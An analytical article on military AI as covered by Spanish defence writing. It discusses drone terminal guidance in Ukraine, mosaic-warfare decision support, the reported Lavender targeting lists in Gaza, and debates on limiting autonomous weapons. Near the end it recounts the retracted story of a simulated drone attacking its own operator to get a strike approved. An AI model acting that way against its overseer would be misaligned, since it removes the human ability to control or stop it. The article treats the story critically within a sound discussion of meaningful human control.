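# Revista Ejércitos on military AI and autonomous weapons

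## The magazine, its publisher and its authors

Revista Ejércitos is a Spanish-language online magazine on defence and military technology. Its founder, start year, funding and subscription terms are unconfirmed, as are the names of its regular writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and drones.

One article with a named contributor and a date is "ORBAT invasión de Ucrania (Rusia)" by G. Vallejo, which the magazine published on 20 July 2022. An ORBAT, or order of battle, lists the units in a force and the formations they belong to. The Spanish Navy, Armada (2022), cited the article in the December issue of its own journal as the place to find the complete Russian order of battle for the invasion. The journal used it for reference data. The surrounding argument, that Russia had committed three quarters of its battalion tactical groups and was short of men to sustain the operation, relies on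 a paper by C. Frías for the Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies. This single footnote is weak evidence that Spanish military writers consult the magazine, and a list of Russian units doesn't show the magazine's or Vallejo's views on autonomous weapons.

The magazine is easy to confuse with Revista Ejército, without the final "s", which is the official journal of the Spanish Army. It dates from 30 September 1939 and published its 1000th issue in 2026, which opens with congratulations from King Felipe VI and the defence minister. Officers run the journal; in November 2022 its director was Brigadier General Javier García Blázquez, its editor-in-chief was a colonel, and its editorial board consisted of colonels and lieutenant colonels.

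The mix-up matters because the official journal covers the same subjects. The cover of that November issue, Revista Ejército (2022), advertises a story on drones that hunt armoured vehicles. In 2019 the journal also carried an article by Major General Ángel Guinea Cabezas de Herrera on autonomous weapon systems as the next revolution in military affairs. Neither piece appeared in the online magazine. A third title, the Defence Ministry's Revista Española de Defensa, also covers military AI. The quickest check is the form of the reference. The official journal has numbered issues and a Ministry of Defence imprint, while the Navy's citation of Vallejo gives the short title "Ejércitos", a full date and a web link.

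A signed article is weak evidence of what its publisher believes. Revista Ejército prints a notice that its articles give only their authors' opinions, so Guinea's article is not a statement of Army policy, despite the author's rank and the journal's official standing. The notice covers only that journal, but it is sensible to read an online magazine in much the same way, whether or not it prints a disclaimer. An editorial issued in the magazine's own name states its position, while a signed analysis gives the contributor's view. A long run of articles on one subject shows that the editors find it interesting, but not that they agree with the contributors, who may not agree with each other.

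### Basic terms

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. For example, a crew might send a drone to patrol an area, where its software searches the camera image for tanks and attacks any it recognises. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but nobody chooses the particular tank.

The University of Navarra's *Auge de la IA en el ámbito militar y sus riesgos* separates such weapons from automatic ones, which have been in use for more than a century. Its example of an automatic weapon is the anti-personnel mine, which works without human intervention and does not distinguish between a threat, an ally and a civilian. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that uses AI and advanced algorithms to decide on the use of force. This definition depends on the technology inside the weapon, whereas the first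 depends on which choices people have handed over. A weapon that picked its targets by a simple fixed rule, without AI, would be autonomous under the first definition but probably not under Navarra's.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action but leaves the choice to a person. It might compare drone footage with intercepted radio traffic, mark a building as a likely command post and pass the suggestion to an officer, who accepts or rejects it. Such software is for headquarters as much as for the front line. Revista Española de Defensa (2026) describes AI, automation and large-scale data analysis as changing how officers command, as well as weapons and logistics.

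Human control is the degree to which a person understands, approves and can stop a particular use of force. It can vary even when a person is always involved. Control is high if the officer in the example can see the footage behind the suggestion, knows how often the software is wrong in such cases, and has time to call off the strike. It is lower if the officer has a few seconds for each suggestion and sees only a mark on a map, because the officer still approves the strike but understands much less about it.

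## Drones and autonomy in the war in Ukraine

Revista Ejércitos's position on drones in Ukraine is unconfirmed, including how far it thinks they replace artillery and armour and what it thinks Spain should do. Other military publications, many of them in Spanish, have discussed the same questions. They disagree mostly about how much of an attack the drone's software carries out and how much a cheap drone can achieve without support from tanks, artillery and infantry.

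### Jamming and terminal guidance

Much of the argument concerns the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, often straight into the target. Each costs less than a thousand dollars, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2025). The pilot depends on a radio link that carries video back and steering commands out. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies and drowns out the pilot's signal most easily when the drone is close to the jammer and far from the pilot. A jammer on the vehicle under attack therefore tends to break the link on the final approach, when the pilot needs it most.

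One way to counter jamming is to replace the drone's radio with a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which unwinds behind the drone, sometimes for many kilometres. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian drones use such cables. The other way is terminal guidance, software that keeps the drone on a chosen target for the last stretch of flight without a radio link.

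In an attack with terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the video, decides that it is an enemy tank and marks it on the screen. The software stores an image of the marked patch and searches for it in each new frame. If the tank drifts to the left of the picture, the software turns the drone left. If a jammer then cuts the link, the pilot's screen goes blank, but the drone keeps correcting its course until it hits the tank.

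People still search for, identify and choose the target, and the software only steers the drone in the last part of its flight. The drone isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the particular tank it attacks. But once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call it off, even if the tank's crew climbs out to surrender. The same is true of an artillery shell in flight.

StrategyPage describes a Ukrainian system that goes further. Its software looks for targets, the operator confirms which ones are real, and the drone then needs no contact with anyone. Removing only the operator's confirmation would make it an autonomous weapon that finds and attacks its own targets, with much the same camera and software.

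The article also calls the drone resistant to all forms of jamming, which is too strong. The operator needs a working link to see and confirm the target, so jamming before then can still stop the attack. Smoke or a camouflage net might also defeat software that steers by camera.

### What a better hit rate is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that terminal guidance raises an FPV drone's hit rate from 20% to 70%. The average number of drones used per hit is one divided by the hit rate, so it falls from 5 to about 1.4. A commander who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit gains even more, needing 2 drones instead of 11.

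A drone that hits 3.5 times as often can cost up to 3.5 times as much without raising the cost per hit. An army that pays $500 for a drone without guidance software could therefore pay $1,750 for one with it and break even. This calculation ignores the pilots' time, which the software also saves.

The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but in the field they often won't be, because one strong jammer can defeat five drones in a row. Terminal guidance also doesn't help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has marked a target.

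Hit rates for guided and unguided drones in Ukraine are unconfirmed, and a hit does not necessarily destroy a tank. Destroying one takes several FPV drones and experienced pilots, according to Defense News' *Ucrania y Rusia compiten para proteger los tanques de batalla*. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted in the article, says only the best pilots can steer a drone into exactly the right spot. Telegram videos of damaged vehicles are poor evidence of how often drones succeed, because drone units have little reason to post their misses. Terminal guidance may make an average pilot more likely to hit the tank, but software that keeps the drone aimed at the middle of the vehicle won't necessarily hit the weak point in its armour.

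### How autonomous the drones are

El Cronista's *La guerra con drones e IA ya empezó y nadie está listo* claims that drones in Ukraine can already detect, follow and attack targets with no pilot or nearby operator. Olguín Arias (2025), writing from a Chilean Army research centre, similarly claims in *Más allá del poder de fuego* that they can work semi-autonomously or fully autonomously and make operational decisions without direct human intervention.

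*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, describes developers adding limited AI functions to new drones as a step towards drones that run fully on AI. The functions include navigation without GPS, image recognition, locking on to a target and terminal guidance. These tasks are narrow and predictable, and software trained for one of them can run without much processing power or memory, which matters on cheap drones.

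The more modest account is better supported. Olguín Arias's main example is the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that has destroyed Russian armour and air defences. But Olguín Arias also reports that the TB2 has a control link of 150 km and that Russia continually degraded its connection, which would matter far less to a drone that made its own decisions. The photograph accompanying the passage on autonomous swarms shows ordinary reconnaissance drones set out for test flights. Olguín Arias supports the claim that drones learn from their earlier missions by citing a February 2024 piece whose title calls AI drones in Ukraine "the revolution that wasn't".

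The system that StrategyPage described in November 2025, in which an operator confirms each target, is also consistent with the think tank's account. Some unit could since have let a drone attack without confirmation. The change would be small and hard to detect from outside, because a video of the strike would look the same whether or not an operator had confirmed the target.

### Tanks and artillery

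The case against the tank is largely about money. Bojor and Mandache (2025) study FPV attacks on armoured vehicles in *The $500 Drone That Kills a $3M Tank*. At the prices in their title, one tank costs as much as 6,000 drones, so the drones would cost less than the tank even if it took dozens to destroy it.

That comparison leaves out the tank's role in occupying ground, since a drone can destroy a vehicle but can't occupy a village. *La próxima Guerra Relámpago*, issued by the Spanish Army's doctrine command, recounts a Ukrainian attack with robotic systems in which troops then had to replace the machines to hold the ground and keep advancing. The text also compares the arrival of robots to that of the tank in the First World War, and suggests that the Ukrainian attack may matter more for the future of war than the armoured breakthrough to Bastogne in 1944. Its author writes as a leader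 of armoured forces, though, and so has a stake in the tank's survival.

*Los drones no pueden reemplazar a los tanques y la artillería*, a summary from Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, goes further in defending the older weapons. The opinion article it summarises calls it a serious mistake to think that drones could completely replace armour, artillery, rockets and missiles, and argues that an army gains most by combining drones with these weapons. This position is easy to hold because it rejects only complete replacement. An army with a fixed budget faces the harder decision of how many tanks and guns to give up to pay for drones.

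El Cronista's *Defensa invertirá 3000 millones en obuses autopropulsados sobre ruedas y cadenas* reports that Spain's Defence Ministry plans to spend €3 billion on self-propelled howitzers. The order includes 86 wheeled howitzers, each with its own ammunition vehicle. The ministry wants them connected to command networks so that they can hit targets precisely, including moving ships. The purchase fits the view that drones and artillery work together, but it doesn't show that the balance between them is right.

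Drones also threaten armour indirectly, by striking what supports it. Ejército de Tierra's *The Safe Rear Area Is Dead*, another text from the doctrine command, describes Ukrainian strikes on trucks, fuel depots, command posts and railway links behind the Russian front. It argues that the combined effect of these losses can exceed that of destroying an armoured vehicle. This is a stronger argument than the price comparison, because a tank without fuel is out of action however well its crew has protected it. The argument also applies to drone units, which need trucks to bring up batteries and explosives.

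### Who supplies the numbers

Figures on the drone war usually come from one of the two sides, and they often measure different things. Ifri (2025), the French Institute of International Relations, cites a Russian publication's estimate that FPV drones carry out 40 to 50% of all reconnaissance and combat missions. It also cites a Ukrainian estimate that drones of every type flew 86% of Ukraine's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance missions in 2023. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers more kinds of drone and fewer kinds of mission. Neither measures how much damage the drones did.

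The headline of Noticias y Protagonistas' *Los drones del futuro están en Ucrania* (2026) quotes a forecast that Ukraine will produce five million drones this year, against thousands in Europe. The speaker refers to the producers as "we" and adds that the Europeans would surrender to Russia after two days, so the forecast is as much a sales pitch as a statistic. StrategyPage reports that Ukraine uses 30% more drones than Russia, but this figure measures use and can't confirm the production forecast.

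Ukrainian officials are also promoting the country's experience abroad. In *Ucrania creó la primera fuerza de drones del mundo*, Fernández Mainardi (2026) reports on a talk that Colonel Andrii Matsiuk, Ukraine's defence attaché, gave to the Argentine military about Ukraine's air, sea and land drones. Matsiuk is well placed to know how the drone force works, but he is not an independent source on how effective it is.

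The casualty figures are the weakest. A widely circulated estimate attributes about 70% of casualties to drones. Readers can't judge it without knowing who counted the casualties, on which side and over what period, and whether the count includes the wounded. The figure also depends on the counting method, because if a drone spots soldiers and artillery then shells them, the casualties could be attributed to either the drone or the artillery.

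### The Spanish Army's trials

The Spanish Army tested some of these lessons between 7 and 16 April 2026 at a training ground in Viator, near Almería. Revista Española de Defensa's *Probando el futuro* (2026) reports that soldiers from the Legion and other units tried out equipment from about thirty companies and research centres. Colonel Alberto Quero, head of the Army's Future Force Centre, ran the trials and said that newer lessons had overtaken what the Army learned six months earlier, though he did not call the old ones worthless.

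His example was steering ground robots. The Army had found that an operator at a console can't guide one precisely, because the robot's camera doesn't show enough of the way ahead. The Ukrainians therefore fly a drone over the robot to give the operator a wider view, and the soldiers at Viator tried the same thing. Some of the ground vehicles carried weapons, and others carried loads of up to 400 kg, compared with 12 kg for one manufacturer's supply drone.

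The trials also covered defence against drones. One device was a large radio-frequency rifle with a range of up to a kilometre. It takes over the signal guiding a drone and either forces the drone down or sends it back to where it came from, revealing the enemy's position. Because the rifle needs a signal to take over, it would not work on drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which make up between a quarter and a third of the drones in Ukraine if StrategyPage's figures are right. It also would not stop a drone with terminal guidance that had already locked on.

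A defender has to destroy those drones or block their view. Carlos Sancha of Destinus told Revista Española de Defensa that the company's interceptor approaches an attacking drone at 300 km/h, moves in a few metres below its tail and explodes, and that it costs only 10% more than the drone it destroys.

Such prices come from people with something to sell and are not always consistent. Iván González, a partner in the Spanish drone maker Asedios Group, said an interceptor missile can cost eight or ten times as much as an attack drone. But his example was an Iranian Shahed at a few thousand dollars and its interceptor at a million, a ratio in the hundreds. Either ratio supports his point that a mass of cheap drones can exhaust a defence built on missiles, but the two would lead to very different decisions about how many missiles to keep.

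The soldiers' own remarks are more useful as evidence because they include criticism. A legionnaire who flew the Q-Slam 40, an anti-tank loitering munition, said it was hard to handle in strong winds and that the unit had told the manufacturer. A loitering munition circles over an area until its operator finds a target. The Q-Slam 40 costs around €30,000, some thirty times as much as an FPV drone, so it would have to be far more reliable or destructive to be worth buying instead.

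If lessons about drones go out of date in six months, as Quero suggested, that is a problem for a large army, which plans over much longer periods. Spain's modernisation plan, Force 2035, dates from 2018, and a howitzer stays in service for decades. It would make sense to buy drones in small batches and change the design often. Quero said that small Spanish companies made such changes quickly. Written advice would go out of date too, so an article from early 2025 on which drones Spain should buy may already be wrong, even if its reasoning was good at the time.

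The trials also don't show what Spain can field. Major Joaquín Peralta, of the Army staff, said that many of the weapons on show were not in service, and that other departments decide what to buy. A member of the Spanish military interviewed in Ara's *Can't speak for the other European armies* said that on drones "we are clearly not yet as advanced as we would like". The Legion's brigade in Almería now makes its own drones in a laboratory, according to El Español's *La revolución no tripulada de la Legión* (2026).

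## AI in command, target selection in Gaza and the limits on autonomous weapons

On 7 March 2024 Revista Ejércitos published an opinion article by Christian Villanueva, "La guerra contra la inercia" ("The war against inertia"). Colom-Piella (2026) cites it in *El poder militar en la era de la revolución digital* when discussing why armies are slow to turn new technology into usable forces. Colom-Piella blames slow programmes, rigid purchasing rules, aversion to risk and a habit of valuing the single tank or aircraft above the system it belongs to. The citation suggests that Villanueva makes a similar complaint, but it doesn't show what Villanueva thinks software should do in a headquarters. The views of the magazine's authors on mosaic warfare, Israel's targeting software and a ban on autonomous weapons are unconfirmed.

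### Mosaic warfare

Mosaic warfare is a US concept of fighting with many small, networked units that software combines as needed. It is a response to the weakness of large platforms. A warship carries radar, missiles and the officers who decide when to fire, so sinking it removes all three at once, and a replacement takes years. Colom-Piella describes spreading these functions over smaller, cheaper units so that the force can rearrange itself after losses, like the tiles of a mosaic.

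Suppose a small drone films a vehicle under some trees, and a separate sensor picks up radar signals from the same place. Software compares the two reports, finds that they probably come from the same object and labels it an air defence launcher. It then looks for weapons within range and compares how soon each could arrive and whether it might be needed elsewhere. A rocket battery could hit the launcher in four minutes but is short of ammunition, so the software proposes a nearby loitering munition that could reach it in two.

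A commander then looks at the evidence, checks whether civilians are nearby, and approves, changes or rejects the proposal. After approval, the network sends the target's position to the munition's crew, and the drone films the result. Because the commander decides, the software in this example is a decision-support system.

Officers call the sequence from detection to attack a kill chain. Colom-Piella explains that armed forces increasingly think of it as a web, in which a target report can reach a weapon by several routes. The extra routes make an attack more likely to succeed. If a route has four links and each works 80% of the time under jamming, the whole route works 41% of the time. With three such routes, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one works is 79%.

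The figure falls to about 71% if all three routes share one link to the commander, and adding more routes could never raise it above 80%. The need for human approval can therefore become the weakest point in a network that is otherwise hard to break. An army can fix this by authorizing several officers to approve attacks or, more cheaply, by making the weapon autonomous, so that it can attack without approval.

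Speed creates a similar pressure. ACAMI's *Del dato al efecto* (2025), from Spain's academy of military sciences, describes a network that rearranges the routes between sensors and weapons in seconds, even when the enemy disrupts the radio spectrum. That doesn't mean a commander can make a good decision in seconds. In a hypothetical attack that takes 20 minutes from detection to impact, the commander uses two of them. If software makes everything else ten times faster, the whole process takes 3.8 minutes and the commander accounts for more than half of it. Any further large gain has to come from reducing the commander's time.

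La República's *El Pentágono prevé papel más importante para la IA en la definición* (2026), a Bloomberg story from June, reports that the Pentagon, in its revised guidance on choosing targets, foresees a larger role for AI.

Colom-Piella worries that as the pace of combat rises, people are left to supervise automated processes, which, for psychological and organisational reasons, they do less well than they expect. An officer who has approved a hundred sound proposals is likely to check the next one less carefully.

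Communications will also fail, and Colom-Piella argues that armies should treat this as normal by training units to fight with intermittent radio and unreliable satellite navigation, accepting slower reactions and giving junior commanders more freedom to act. This advice is sensible, but it sacrifices some of the speed that makes the concept attractive. ACAMI adds that connecting everything to everything will cause friction without common standards for data and equipment.

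Analysts disagree about how much of this is new. Instituto Franklin's *Guerra multidominio y mosaico*, a summary of Guillermo Pulido's 2021 book, predicts a revolutionary change in military operations. Colom-Piella says that AI, data and automation don't amount to a military revolution by themselves, because what an army gains from them depends on its doctrine and organisation. Colom-Piella's view seems better founded, since the summary describes a way of fighting that the United States was still designing and testing.

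### Lavender and the Gospel

Most public argument about military AI concerns weapons that attack by themselves. In *Más que robots asesinos*, Gómez de Ágreda (2024) notes that these "killer robots" are more visible because they are lethal, but focuses on AI in wartime decisions. The war in Gaza is an important case because the disputed software there only proposes targets, and people order the strikes.

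The main account is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972, an Israeli online magazine, and its sister publication Local Call. According to Common Dreams, six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets spoke to him. They described two main systems. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures, and Lavender marks people.

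Abraham (2024) reports in *Lavender* that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known militants and looked for similar patterns in other people's behaviour and contacts. Someone then has to decide how high a score makes a person a suspect. A lower threshold catches more militants but also marks more people with no connection to an armed group.

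The officers told +972 Magazine that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes a third system, called "Where's Daddy?", that followed the people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they went home. Their families were often there, so even a correct identification could lead to a strike that killed civilians.

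One officer told Abraham that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the person was male. Abraham reports that the army had approved this use of the lists after its staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its material. The military said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own directives.

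The accounts conflict partly because the statement sets out what analysts were required to do, while the officers described what they did. On that point, both could be true if analysts didn't follow the rules. The disagreement over whether Lavender identified suspects at all is harder to reconcile. Because the officers were anonymous, outsiders can't check how much each of them saw, but the officers were describing their own work and could be punished for speaking. The military had access to the records, but it also had an obvious interest in denying the charge.

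Having several news reports on Lavender adds little to the evidence. Fortune (2024) and Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) both retell or excerpt the +972 investigation, so they rely on the same officers' accounts.

A 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, also argues publicly for this sort of system. It calls for a machine that would produce large numbers of targets during a war, and describes people as a bottleneck in finding and approving them. The book shows that a senior officer saw the time people take as a problem to solve, as one would expect from the arithmetic of mosaic warfare, but it doesn't prove that officers approved strikes in 20 seconds.

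### What the numbers imply

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it misidentified about 3,700. At 20 seconds each, officers could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. One person working eight hours a day would finish in 26 days, and a team of ten in less than three.

The error rate is an estimate. If the army's sample contained 400 names, for example, normal sampling error would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. This range assumes that the staff who checked the sample recognised every mistake and that the army kept the same threshold afterwards. A lower threshold would probably have raised the rate.

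A check that only confirms the person's sex would remove few of these errors. If one in ten of the wrongly marked people were women and officers caught all of them, they would take 370 names off the list and leave 3,330 mistakes among the remaining 36,630. The error rate would fall only from 10% to 9.1%, even though officers had reviewed each target individually.

None of this shows how many people Israel killed by mistake, because being on the list did not mean being attacked. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, refers to strikes on "thousands" of targets, which could be a small or large part of the 37,000. The army also did not choose whom to attack from the list at random. If officers started with senior commanders, whom they knew more about, the error rate among actual strikes may have been below 10%. If they attacked whoever was easiest to find at home, it may have been higher, because civilians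 have less reason to hide.

The estimate of total review time is also uncertain because the 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of checks before a bombing. The army may have spent no time reviewing people it never planned to attack, and other officers may have taken longer, so the real total could be well above or below 206 hours.

The figures also leave out bystanders. An error here means marking the wrong person, so a strike that killed the right person and six relatives would count as a success. Common Dreams reported that at least 32,975 Palestinians had been killed by early April 2024. That total is close to 37,000 by coincidence, since it counts deaths in the war, while the 37,000 were suspects, many of them still alive.

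### A ban, binding limits or existing law

Lavender complicates the legal debate because most proposals concern autonomous weapons, and Lavender isn't one. The UN report *Informe del Relator Especial sobre las ejecuciones extrajudiciales, sumarias o arbitrarias* (Heyns, 2013) already used the common definition of these weapons, which depends on whether a person intervenes after activation. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has intervened, so a ban based on this definition would not cover Lavender.

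*El desarrollo normativo, ético y tecnológico de los Sistemas Autónomos Letales* (Moll Santa Isabel, 2024) uses a narrower definition, which requires autonomy, lethality and AI that learns by itself. A drone that targets people with fixed image-recognition software might fall outside a treaty written in those terms, because it stops learning when it leaves the factory. Governments have argued for years about a definition partly because it would determine which of their own weapons they would have to give up.

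Supporters of a total ban object to machines killing people without a human decision. They also fear an arms race, and wars that start more easily because the attacker risks none of its own soldiers. A ban is simple, since nobody has to judge how much supervision is enough. Its main weakness is that the states most able to build the weapons may refuse to join. Moll Santa Isabel also warns that terrorist groups could acquire the weapons. A ban could make them harder to obtain, but it wouldn't bind those groups.

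Binding limits would allow some autonomy and prohibit the rest. Colom-Piella says the task is to decide which jobs armies can automate, against which targets and under what supervision, and to set criteria for testing and use that others can verify. Inspectors could examine a drone's range, or whether its software recognises people as well as vehicles, but they would struggle to establish whether an operator confirmed a particular strike, as with the drones in Ukraine.

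Moll Santa Isabel, a colonel in the Spanish Air and Space Force, describes four levels of human supervision: a person must confirm every task, must confirm only certain tasks, can watch and step in at will, or has no role after activation. The colonel places "meaningful human control", the term experts have converged on, in the middle two levels, reasoning that confirming every task would defeat the system's purpose and that a person with no role after activation has no control.

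The Gaza reports show a problem with this scale. By the officers' account, a person approved every target, which is close to the highest level, yet the approval had little effect. A useful rule would also have to cover how much time and information the reviewer gets, and whether the reviewer can refuse without penalty. Such a rule need not take an unmanageable amount of officers' time. At ten minutes each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or a month for 25 officers working eight hours a day. A month is a long time in a war, but the army wouldn't have to review the whole list before its first strike.

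The argument for relying on existing humanitarian law is that it already covers every weapon and every method of choosing targets, including Lavender, without requiring an agreed definition of autonomy. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal.

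But each state carries out that check on its own weapons. Moll Santa Isabel points out that the United States has not ratified the protocol and that only a few countries have documented procedures for reviewing weapons. The law also depends on someone being able to judge whether an attack is proportionate and answer for it afterwards. Heyns questioned how far programmers could make a machine comply with the law, and called on states to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on a framework.

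Moll Santa Isabel suggests that commanders might reasonably trust a system they can't understand if it keeps producing the results they want. That is plausible for a task like predicting engine failures, where conditions are fairly stable. It is riskier in war, because an enemy will look for decoys and false signals that the tests did not include. An officer who doesn't know why the software chose a target will find it hard to tell when the enemy has fooled it.

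The article's most dramatic evidence for caution is a thought experiment about badly chosen goals, which it recounts as a US simulation in which a drone attacked its own operator for refusing permission to strike. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who told the story at a conference in 2023, later said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the simulation. The sampling error and hurried reviews in the Lavender case are less dramatic but are better reasons to worry.

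### The UN talks and Spain

The main negotiations take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013. The forum works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Moll Santa Isabel reports that seventy countries called for regulation in a 2022 joint statement, but only about twenty supported a total ban by early 2024. Most participants accepted the need for meaningful human control and eleven principles, but did not agree on how to apply them. The UN secretary-general wanted a ban in place by 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the talks have produced one.

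The gap between seventy countries and twenty suggests that binding limits have a better chance than a complete ban. But it is weak evidence about the outcome, because the count gives a state with no drone industry the same weight as one that exports thousands of drones.

The outcome of the 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña and Spain's position there are unconfirmed. Spain's 2020 national AI strategy offers a general guide to its approach. In Moll Santa Isabel's summary, trustworthy AI needs continuous human supervision, understandable decisions and traceable data. The strategy is civilian and sets no standard for how long an officer should spend on a target. Moll Santa Isabel, who works on the Eurofighter programme, expects states to build autonomous weapons whatever the talks produce, and wants people to keep the power to intervene at least until the designs are reliable.
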